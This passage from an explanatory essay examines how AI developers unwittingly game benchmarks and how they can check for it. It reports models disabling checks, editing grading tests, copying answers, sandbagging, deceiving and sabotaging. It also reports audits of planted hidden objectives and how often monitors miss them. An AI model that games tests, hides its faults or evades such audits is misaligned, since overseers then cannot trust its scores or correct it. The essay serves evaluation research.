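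They then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

| Training material | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
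| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and good reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with good behaviour and good reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The difference between 15 and 3 percent is striking because the model resisted temptation in every example in both sets. To produce the better set, the researchers told Claude to respond with its values in mind, then removed that instruction before training. The responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation and less likely to ignore the bad option. (The researchers had turned off the model's separate written reasoning, so these were explanations in the response itself.)

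In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. A user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, for example. Claude takes no action and uses no tools, so these examples look much less like the tests. Training on them still had the same effect as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour.

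Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A misaligned model becomes more likely to pass the tests that its training resembles. The researchers still think this training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular trick, but they regard blackmail as a symptom of something broader.

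The quality of the explanations mattered. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, close to where it had started. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These effects persisted through later reinforcement learning.

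The 1 percent figure calls for some caution. The researchers compared many versions of the training material on these tests, so the best score is probably partly due to selection. They also used an older version of the audit, and all this work used one company's models. But luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 19 percent and 1 percent, or why the best examples looked so little like the tests.

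The guards that worked best on Claude and on the car pictures both addressed more than the failure developers had noticed. Labelling both cues left the image model with little to rely on except the car. The advice and documents gave Claude reasons that could apply in situations nobody had written an example for. Developers also looked for evidence of success beyond the measure that training had targeted, by testing the image model on every combination of misleading cues and auditing Claude on behaviour that its advice examples did not cover.

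The audit could still cover only situations that someone had thought of. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in new high-stakes scenarios and found four more kinds of failure, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

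## The argument that developers cannot notice their own gaming, and the replies

New scenarios can expose failures that earlier audits missed, provided somebody thinks to write them. A pessimist would say that developers who game a benchmark unwittingly have no reason to bother, because nothing they see suggests a problem. The pessimist's argument has four premises:

1. Developers know their system mainly through the measures they steer by, meaning the results they use to decide what to change.
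2. Steering by a measure weakens its power to reveal a shortcut.
3. Introspection does not make up the loss.
4. Developers have no other independent source of information about the system.

If all four are true, a team whose system uses a shortcut sees much the same results as a team whose system has really improved, and it will announce an improvement in good faith. But this shows only that developers would notice less often, because a weakened measure still reveals some shortcuts. To show that they cannot notice, the pessimist has to claim that steering makes a measure useless. That was true of the gender-bias measure that gave every treated word a perfect score, but it isn't true in general.

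### How far the first three premises hold

Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its billions of parameters, so developers depend heavily on test results. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it scored well, though some testers were uneasy about it. But a company also knows things that aren't in its test scores. Its data team knows whether it added half a million worked mathematics problems to the training data last month, and its support staff know what customers complain about. So the first premise is truer of the people who write the announcement than of the company as a whole.

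Good evidence supports the claim that steering weakens a measure, but the size of the effect varies enormously. In Google's accidental experiment, a penalty on written reasoning reduced mentions of hacking, while hacking itself seems to have increased. On the image benchmarks, years of competition left the ranking of models almost unchanged. A developer needs to know which of these cases theirs resembles, but can't tell from the score.

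Introspection is about as unhelpful as the pessimist thinks. The psychologists who dropped conditions from their experiments knew they were doing it but had no idea how much it mattered. Records are more useful than memory. A team that logged 50 variants tested on the same 500 questions can calculate that luck may have added about 4.6 points to the winner's score, and the calculation doesn't depend on the team being honest with itself. Such a log is a source of information other than the score, so it counts against the fourth premise.

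That premise is the weakest of the four. A source of evidence helps only if it looks different when the system uses the shortcut, and only if the team hasn't already used that source to guide its work. Developers have several candidates, including the text of the tests, the system's raw output and their own daily use of the system.

### OpenAI retires its own test

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or change request from a public software project. The model has to change the code, and the project's own tests grade the result. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete, so in August 2024 OpenAI released a subset that people had checked. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

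Eighteen months later the company disowned it, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It audited 27.6 percent of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is

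0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.164

or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, while the best model was failing 19 percent. Flawed tests could therefore account for most of what was left to gain.

OpenAI also found contamination, as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. The two faults make each other worse. Ganhotra (2026) explains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that some tests reject a correct answer unless it matches a detail the task never mentions, such as a function's name. A competent programmer could easily fail such a test, but a model that remembered the original fix would pass.

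This is a clear counterexample to the fourth premise. OpenAI had released the benchmark and used it to track its own progress, but still found that the benchmark no longer worked. It found this by examining the test files, which training a model does not change.

The pessimist can fairly reply that OpenAI looked for flaws because progress had stalled, and that its audit of the tests started with tasks that models failed. A flaw that kept raising everyone's scores would not have prompted it to look. Researchers who rerun only suspiciously low results can miss such flaws for the same reason.

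Later events give some support to both sides. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. Five software engineers reviewed each suspect task, and OpenAI concluded that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. So OpenAI caught its own mistake, this time while scores were still climbing. But the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

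### Sakana AI and a check that anyone could run

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced an AI system that writes low-level code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The company reported that this code made some common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Within days, outsiders had tested the published code, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large gain. The AI system had found a flaw in the evaluation program. That program also calculated the right answer by the standard method, and the generated code could read that answer from memory instead of computing it. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and began correcting its results.

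Sakana's developers believed their own figures, and outsiders had to correct them. But Sakana had the same code as its critics and could have checked the figures independently before the announcement by timing the code with a separate program, so the case is weaker evidence for the pessimist than it looks. Luu's regex engine also looked impressive until somebody spent a minute checking it.

### Shelving a model that failed

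Developers' own tests can also reveal problems in a model they were about to sell. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal's report mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

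OpenAI clearly noticed something and acted on it, at some disadvantage to itself. But a failed test is the easy case when the question is unwitting gaming, because tuning a model towards a test makes false passes more likely and does little to produce false failures. A failure is therefore believable even when a pass would not be. The episode shows that the tests could still detect deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how many faults of other kinds they would have missed.

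The same difficulty applies to the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. A pass means roughly what it meant before if the company started again with a different recipe, but less if it adjusted GPT-6.1 until the tests came out well, for the reasons given in the worked example about discarding and adjusting.

### Staff who use their own models

Engineers at AI companies use their employers' models every day on tasks that no benchmark designer chose. This use looks like an ideal source of independent evidence about the models, because the tasks keep changing and the engineers soon find out whether the code runs.

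Suppose that 1,000 employees each give a model ten jobs a day, and that a shortcut causes a visible failure in one job out of 1,000. The company gets ten examples every day, but each employee sees one only about every 100 working days and will probably put it down to an ordinary bug, so nobody will see the pattern unless somebody collects the cases.

Complaints alone are hard to interpret. 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks* describes an internal message board where, by one employee's estimate, staff had posted "high hundreds / thousands" of anti-AI jokes in a year. The employee said that the number jumps when Google announces products, updates a model, or has trouble with Jetski, its internal coding tool. A manager who followed the jokes would learn that people were annoyed, but not whether the cause was a worse model, a broken tool, or an irritating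 announcement.

Daily use can also stop being independent. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay on Claude's overselling for Redwood Research in April 2026, found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably worse behaved than Anthropic's system cards had suggested. Greenblatt gives several possible reasons:

- Greenblatt's own usage was unusual, with long, difficult, unsupervised projects whose results were hard to check.
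- Anthropic had overfitted to its metrics and to its experience of using the models internally.
- Something else was at work, perhaps commercial incentives to understate the problems or other biases.

A company can overfit a model to its employees' experience through ordinary good management. Staff report the failures that bother them, the company trains the next model to avoid those failures, and the reports stop. The employees' good experience has then become another measure that the company optimizes for. If the staff mostly do programming work that they supervise closely, the model can become pleasant to work with at Anthropic while still taking shortcuts on somebody else's unsupervised research project.

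Greenblatt found that AI reviewers, which can check far more work than people could read, were too easy to fool. Some accepted a misleading write-up even after Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Their ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. Reviewers caught more when their instructions named the kind of cheating, but this helps only with shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

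This evidence comes mainly from one expert's impressions and conversations with other users, and Greenblatt gives no failure rates. It is still the most direct evidence that a company can see its own model differently than an outsider does. Greenblatt gives about a 70 percent chance that the faults the essay describes will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but expects similar problems to last on work where even experts disagree about quality.

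### The Gemini 4 dispute

In the autumn of 2026, people inside Google disagreed about this question. The company knew it had fallen behind in coding. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* relays a Bloomberg report, based on ten current and former employees, that Google had delayed its next flagship model because its coding fell short of internal goals. Google had changed the training data to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing. In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quoted an employee saying "We're behind". Google eventually dropped the delayed version, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

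Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model had leading scores on several benchmarks and beat OpenAI's Astra on a test of security skills. The same day, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees doubted whether the scores matched the model's performance in use. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, summarised the Bloomberg report in English. 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* and 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026) retell it at greater length in Chinese.

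People with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did well on the usual benchmarks but less well on real jobs from employees, and that it struggled with some coding tasks. One singled out front-end design. Two people familiar with the model thought it showed signs of "benchmaxxing", industry slang for concentrating on test scores at the expense of a useful product. Edwin Chen, founder of the AI start-up Surge AI, compared this to boasting about a child's SAT score.

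Google said that reports of poor performance in areas such as coding were inaccurate. It pointed to remarks the week before by Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he had complete confidence in the team and no doubt that Google was at the frontier. An employee familiar with the model's development told Bloomberg that people inside the company broadly agreed that Gemini 4 was a frontier model. According to 凤凰网, this employee also denied that Google's models did badly on messy, real coding tasks, and said the company had tested them rigorously.

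Some employees thought that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster, and that Gemini 4 would trail them in some areas even at its best. Others thought it had caught up. 鲍 adds that one insider considered it strong at tasks involving several media, such as extracting information from video.

All these people could have been telling the truth. A team that builds websites and a team that processes video would form different opinions of the same model. Employees who talk to a reporter are not a random sample. Those who had watched Gemini 3.5 Pro fail may have expected its successor to disappoint, and they knew which model they were using. Kavukcuoglu's confidence in the team is little or no evidence about the model, since von Osten was completely confident too.

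### What would have settled it

Google could have tested the complaint directly. It could have taken recent coding jobs from its own projects, given each one to Gemini 4 and to a rival model, and asked engineers who knew the code which result they would rather use, without telling them which model produced which. If engineers really preferred the rival's work 60 percent of the time, about 200 comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they preferred it 55 percent of the time, Google would need about 780 comparisons. A company with tens of thousands of engineers could collect that many quickly.

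This would show which model was better at Google's work, but it wouldn't show benchmark gaming, because a model can score well without gaming when a test leaves out what its users need. That explanation fits weak front-end design well, since automated tests can check whether a program runs but are poor at judging whether a web page looks right. Google would also have needed freshly written tasks in the style of the benchmarks to distinguish gaming from an incomplete test.

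| Gemini 4 against its rival on fresh benchmark-style tasks | On blind comparisons of real work | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lead | Leads | The scores reflect real ability |
| Loses its lead | Behind | Google fitted the model to the particular test items, or they were in its training data |
| Keeps its lead | Behind on all kinds of coding | The model had extra practice with the format |
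| Keeps its lead | Behind only on front-end design | The benchmarks don't cover design |

The real results could have been messier, but even rough results would have been better evidence than the doubters' impressions or the general agreement the other employee described. That employee's assurance about rigorous testing is strong evidence only if the tests included work that had played no part in developing the model, rather than just the tests that had guided it.

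Later rankings don't settle the matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Gemini 4 Neon, which replaced Argon in the Gemini app in November, came third on the Artificial Analysis index. Neon is a different model from Argon, and the index is built from benchmarks, so both doubters and believers could have predicted a high ranking.

### Suspecting, locating and measuring

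The Gemini 4 dispute suggests a more modest version of the pessimist's conclusion, that developers can suspect gaming but can't locate or measure it without help. Two insiders named what they thought was wrong, just as some GPT-4o testers had felt that the new version was slightly off. Neither company could tell from these suspicions which part of the training was responsible or how many points of the score to discount.

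It is roughly true that developers usually fail to notice their own gaming, but the claim that they cannot is too strong. OpenAI identified individual flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and roughly measured the effect by suppressing patterns inside the model. OpenAI also searched past training runs automatically and found which grader had seen written reasoning, and how often.

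Developers can also measure contamination better than anyone else, because they hold the training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models' performance differed by 32 to 62.5 percent between the problems most similar to their pretraining data and those least similar. Some of the gap may arise because common problems are easier, but a company could repeat the comparison on its own data.

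In each of these successes, somebody was looking for a particular fault and had a way to find it that did not depend on the headline score. None of them measured the total effect of gaming on the score. OpenAI can count the flawed tasks it found and still not know what GPT-5.2 would score if it had never seen any of the fixes. To measure that, developers need tasks that have had no influence on the system, such as a private test, and even then they would measure only the kinds of gaming those tasks can reveal. Outsiders would face the same limit. Their advantage is mostly that they haven't spent the past year adjusting the system and don't need it to do well.

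### Incentives

Even if developers want to know whether they are gaming a benchmark, as assumed so far, their company may reward them for not finding out. This is a separate problem because better evidence doesn't fix it.

Customers commonly judge models by their scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 heads of corporate technology which found that outside benchmarks had become a routine part of choosing a model, and imagines a director who reorganises a team after reading "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation. When investors learned that Gemini was late, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than three percent. 鲍 quotes a Bloomberg analyst who puts the cost of a single training run for a leading model at up to $400 million. An engineer who proposes one more check before a launch is asking colleagues to risk a great deal for a result that will be neutral at best.

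People may also keep what they know to themselves. The Google employees who spoke to Axios asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. If employees who doubt a model don't tell the colleagues who describe it to the public, those colleagues can sincerely publish a misleading score even though others at the company have evidence against it.

Developers sometimes have an incentive to be honest, or at least to be candid about a particular test. Customers complain when a coding assistant doesn't work, so Greenblatt expects the easily noticed faults to disappear first. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially makers of open models, look better than they are. Such a motive wouldn't make the audit wrong, but it would mean that a company's willingness to expose a test on which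 its competitors are catching up is weak evidence of how it would treat a test that only it was winning.

One rough way to tell ignorance from incentives is to look at what developers do once they have the evidence. Sakana corrected its results within days of learning about the flaw, which suggests it hadn't known. The larger companies' handling of memorisation is harder to excuse as ignorance. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro score and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic put a similar footnote under the scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that the companies saw enough to add the footnotes but went on publishing the numbers. OpenAI also withheld its task-by-task verdicts from both SWE-bench audits, so nobody outside can recalculate a score using only the sound tasks.

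Companies now also report results on their own secret tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5 percent for the previous model, but did not describe what the benchmark contained. A secret test is harder for outsiders to contaminate, but the model's developers control it and nobody else can check it. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those from secret tests, to come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers found and removed, any unstated requirements, the precautions against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the test, if one exists.

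## Checks that could reveal optimisation toward passing tests

The audit trail that Ganhotra wants would help only if it recorded checks that a gamed system would probably have failed. Developers can change a test and see whether the score drops, or examine how the model reached its answers. Every check misses some kinds of gaming, so developers also need to find out how often each check passes a system that uses a shortcut.

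### New questions

The most direct check is to write new questions that closely match an old benchmark and compare models' scores on the two. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of problems that the company Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

This comparison needs a lot of questions. If a model gets about 80 percent right on two sets of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is

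√(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A 10-point gap would be unmistakable, but a 2-point gap could easily be luck. With only 164 problems in each set, the size of HumanEval, the standard error is 4.4 points, and even an 8-point gap would be doubtful. The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange, as the people who rebuilt the ImageNet test found.

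Developers can avoid writing new questions by using ones first published after they collected the training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. Ability can't explain a difference that large unless the recent problems were much harder.

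Using recent questions is less of a safeguard when a model can use the internet during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that such a model can look up the answer to a problem that is newer than the model. New questions also can't show whether a model has practised a question format. Giving every model the same extra practice is a better check for that.

### Altered and repeated questions

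Developers can also change a question's surface details without changing its logic, for instance by renaming the people in it or rearranging a picture. A model that relies on a remembered answer or a particular phrase will get some of the versions wrong.

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 original questions and three variations on each, then ran every version six times per model. From these runs, they estimated how often a model would give 16 correct answers, four for each of the four versions of a question.

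The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for only 86 percent of the question families on average. If each answer had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, the figure would be about 60 percent. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, some of which they got wrong every time. Small differences on single tries also became large when the models had to be consistent. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

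Only some of this inconsistency looks like a shortcut. In 8 percent of the wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. But 73 percent of the wrong attempts were errors in reading pictures, such as miscounting the keys on a ring, which isn't gaming. A developer who finds inconsistency has to read the wrong answers to learn what caused it.

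The failure rates also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one model from a panel of mostly earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual people got 91 percent of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try.

In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, but there were few failures on the other three versions. A developer who had tested only one of those three would have missed the problem, which is why it is worth testing several wordings.

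### Missing information and impossible tasks

If a model can answer a question without information it should need, the test must contain other clues to the answer. Researchers exposed the flaws in SNLI by hiding the premise, and designers of tests about images can hide the image. This check reveals a shortcut in the test, but a given model may not use it, so developers should also compare the model's scores on questions with and without the clues.

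When a model can use software tools, evaluators can block its access to a source that might contain the answers. NIST's *Background* reports that Scale AI found models did about 15 percent worse after it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Scale AI had caught models looking up answers there, but some of the drop could have come from losing access to legitimate material.

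Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, for example by making a program's tests contradict the instructions. An honest model scores zero on these, so any pass is evidence of cheating, and nobody has to judge how the model passed. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates probably overstate cheating on ordinary tasks, where a model can also succeed by doing the work.

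### Reading transcripts

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during a test. When CAISI searched its old transcripts, it found cheating that had not been visible in its scores, as well as the crashed servers. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail under certain conditions, but it disabled the check instead and passed. GPT-5 found a contestant's online write-up of a hacking challenge and copied the secret string that counts as the answer. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one such string in a file that the models could open.

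In the search Hamin and Edelman describe, several language models read each transcript along with the original score and the intended solution. They rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the model had cheated, and listed the messages that supported the rating. The tool reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked each apparent success. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, starting with reviewers that flagged too much helped, because people could discard false alarms more easily than recover missed cases.

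Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman found that models cheated by looking up code in at least 0.1 percent of transcripts, and by disabling checks or writing test-specific code in at least 0.2 percent. Failed attempts were much more common. Several models edited the tests that would be used to grade them, but the scoring program restored the originals before grading. Every model in the hacking challenges tried at least once to guess a secret string, and none succeeded. A developer who counted only successful cheating would have overestimated how honest these models were.

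Publishing transcripts lets other people check too. After users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that models could find fixes in a project's stored history, they reviewed published transcripts to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI had been allowing internet access during the benchmark, but learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they did not. It now runs coding tests offline. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that it has also contributed to a joint paper with the UK's AI Security Institute on building and validating review tools.

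Transcripts are much less useful for finding gaming that happened before the test. A model that memorised an answer in pretraining can write it down, and the transcript looks the same as if the model had known how to solve the problem. CAISI also warns that its transcript-review tool may have missed some cheating, and it can't calculate how much because nobody knows how many cases the transcripts contain.

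### Planting a fault for auditors to find

Researchers can get around that problem by training some models to use a known shortcut, mixing them with clean models, and giving them all to auditors who don't know which is which. The share of models trained to use the shortcut that the auditors clear is an estimate of the false-pass rate.

In an influential exercise of this kind, run by Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high grades by exploiting its graders' biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

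One miss among four teams gives an estimated false-pass rate of 25 percent, but with so few teams the true rate could be from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. The average also doesn't reflect the teams' different levels of access, which matters to outside evaluators because they often have no more access than the fourth team had.

Later that year the company built AI auditors and set them the same exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and pooling the work of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that it had also used the exercise to develop the agents, so it may have overfitted them to the exercise, and these rates may not hold for other models.

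Another of these agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the ones it missed included writing code that works only for the test cases, as the coding assistant did.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a wider range of targets, so they made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including that one. They planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

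The auditor's false-pass rate for the same 14 behaviours ranged from 49 percent on the easiest combination of training methods to 78 percent on the hardest. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one would presumably do better. But a developer can't assume that a false-pass rate measured after one kind of training will still apply after another.

Human auditors can catch sabotage that automated summaries miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic audited five versions of Claude, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company's work. The other two were harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, then a summary report and average scores for each model. The reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who read some of the most suspicious transcripts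 identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores obscured that evidence.

The human auditor knew what kind of fault to look for, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide it. Three catches out of three are also weak evidence of a low false-pass rate, since a check that misses 63 percent of faulty models would catch three in a row 5 percent of the time. Auditors would have to catch 29 planted models without a miss to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below the 10 percent assumed in the worked example about tuning.

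The clean models are as important as the faulty ones, because an auditor who flagged every model would never miss a fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. At first the auditors classified only one model correctly and flagged all three clean ones. With additional methods they classified two correctly. The result comes from a single team, so it can't provide a reliable error rate.

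Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural fault may develop more diffusely. People also plant only faults that they can describe, which excludes shortcuts nobody has imagined, and auditors with similar experience may think of the same ones.

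However, these researchers often trained their models to resist detection, which Taylor and colleagues think may make a fault harder to find than one that arises by accident. Nobody tries to hide unwitting gaming, but a penalty can still conceal it, as happened in Google's accidental experiment. If the planted models have not been trained with a similar penalty, a developer should assume that the real false-pass rate is higher than the measured one.

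### Looking inside the model

Developers can also use planted faults to test tools that examine a model's internal activity. Such tools could in principle detect a shortcut that leaves no trace in the model's answers, and Anthropic found signs of one in its suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

In *AuditBench*, these tools helped only sometimes. They raised the auditor's average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The best tool collected the target model's continuations of many different text openings written by a second language model, without using any internal information. It raised the auditor's overall success rate from 36 to 58 percent.

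Internal evidence was sometimes available, but the auditor failed to interpret it. In the models that wrote code only for the test cases, one tool found activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tried a problem that would have exposed the behaviour. For now, developers seem more likely to benefit from these tools when they already suspect a problem, as Anthropic did with evaluation awareness.

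### Rules that developers set in advance

Some safeguards limit what developers can do with a test instead of looking for gaming afterwards. Physicists who analyse data blind hide the result from themselves until they have settled on a method. In the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, the analysts didn't know the exact frequency of the clock that timed their data, so they couldn't calculate the final answer and adjust their analysis towards it.

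An AI team could ask someone else to run a benchmark and withhold the scores until the team has finalised its training data, settings and rules for discarding failed runs. This would stop the team from repeating only the runs whose scores look too low. Withholding scores wouldn't help if the benchmark contains a shortcut.

Developers could also write down the score they expect before they use a new test. Suppose a team predicts that its model will score 78 percent on fresh problems, and it scores 61. The written prediction makes it harder for the team to forget that the problems had seemed fair beforehand and to decide that they were unfair. A correct prediction is less informative, because a team can accurately predict a high score on a test that has the same flaw as the old one.

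A final test is most valuable if it plays no part in development, like the second Kaggle test that caught Park, and it can serve this purpose only once. Rules such as the Ladder keep a test useful for longer, but they don't remove its shortcuts.

Outside evaluators can enforce such rules better than a team can enforce them on itself. When NIST tests face recognition software, it keeps the images secret, often even after the evaluation, and runs every company's program in the same environment. Evaluators of commercial language models usually have to send their questions to the company's own servers. Truong and colleagues point out that the company could record those questions, so running a test can leak it. They also worry about private evaluators that sell services to the companies they rank.

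### How much secrecy helps

A secret test may not stay useful for long, even though secrecy should prevent people from training on its questions. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably separated the best models. Age strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the test set private made little difference.

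This is weak evidence against private tests, because only four of the 60 were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate whether or not they are secret, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would saturate. A benchmark can also saturate because models have learned to do the task, which secrecy isn't supposed to prevent.

Secrecy also affects what developers train for. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator publishes the tasks, the developer does best by training for exactly those. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from an undisclosed pool, the developer has to prepare for anything that might come up. This can include skills that matter to users but that the evaluator has no test for, as long as the developer thinks they might be tested.

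The benefit fades as the developer learns which tasks have come up. Suppose that N tasks matter to users and the evaluator reveals k of them in each round. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of what matters, the upper limit on the harm to users after t rounds is proportional to

kt / (kt + N)

This favours revealing few tasks, but a score based on few tasks is noisy, with a standard error proportional to 1/√k. With 400 tasks and 50 rounds, the trade-off looks like this:

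| Tasks revealed per round | Noise, compared with one task | Upper limit on harm, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 8 | 35% | 50% |
| 32 | 18% | 80% |

The evaluator can partly escape the trade-off by continually adding tasks in areas the test has neglected. In a simulation based on a general-knowledge benchmark, the harm rose at first and then fell when the evaluator did this, but kept growing when it never did. Few evaluators may be able to add tasks fast enough. HELM, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

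These results assume that the developer deliberately works out what the evaluator is likely to ask. But developers can also optimise for those questions unwittingly, by keeping whichever training mix scored best in each round. Truong and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does, so that outsiders can at least judge the design.

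### Checking the coding assistant

The team with the silent detector could use several of these checks together. Before starting, it should write down what it expects to find and what result would make it withdraw its announcement. Someone outside the team should write new programming problems and withhold them until the end.

Each problem needs hidden tests with different inputs from those in the visible tests. A stored answer or a formula fitted to three inputs is unlikely to pass them, so this check works even if the team has never seen that form of the trick. CAISI recommends hidden tests for the same reason.

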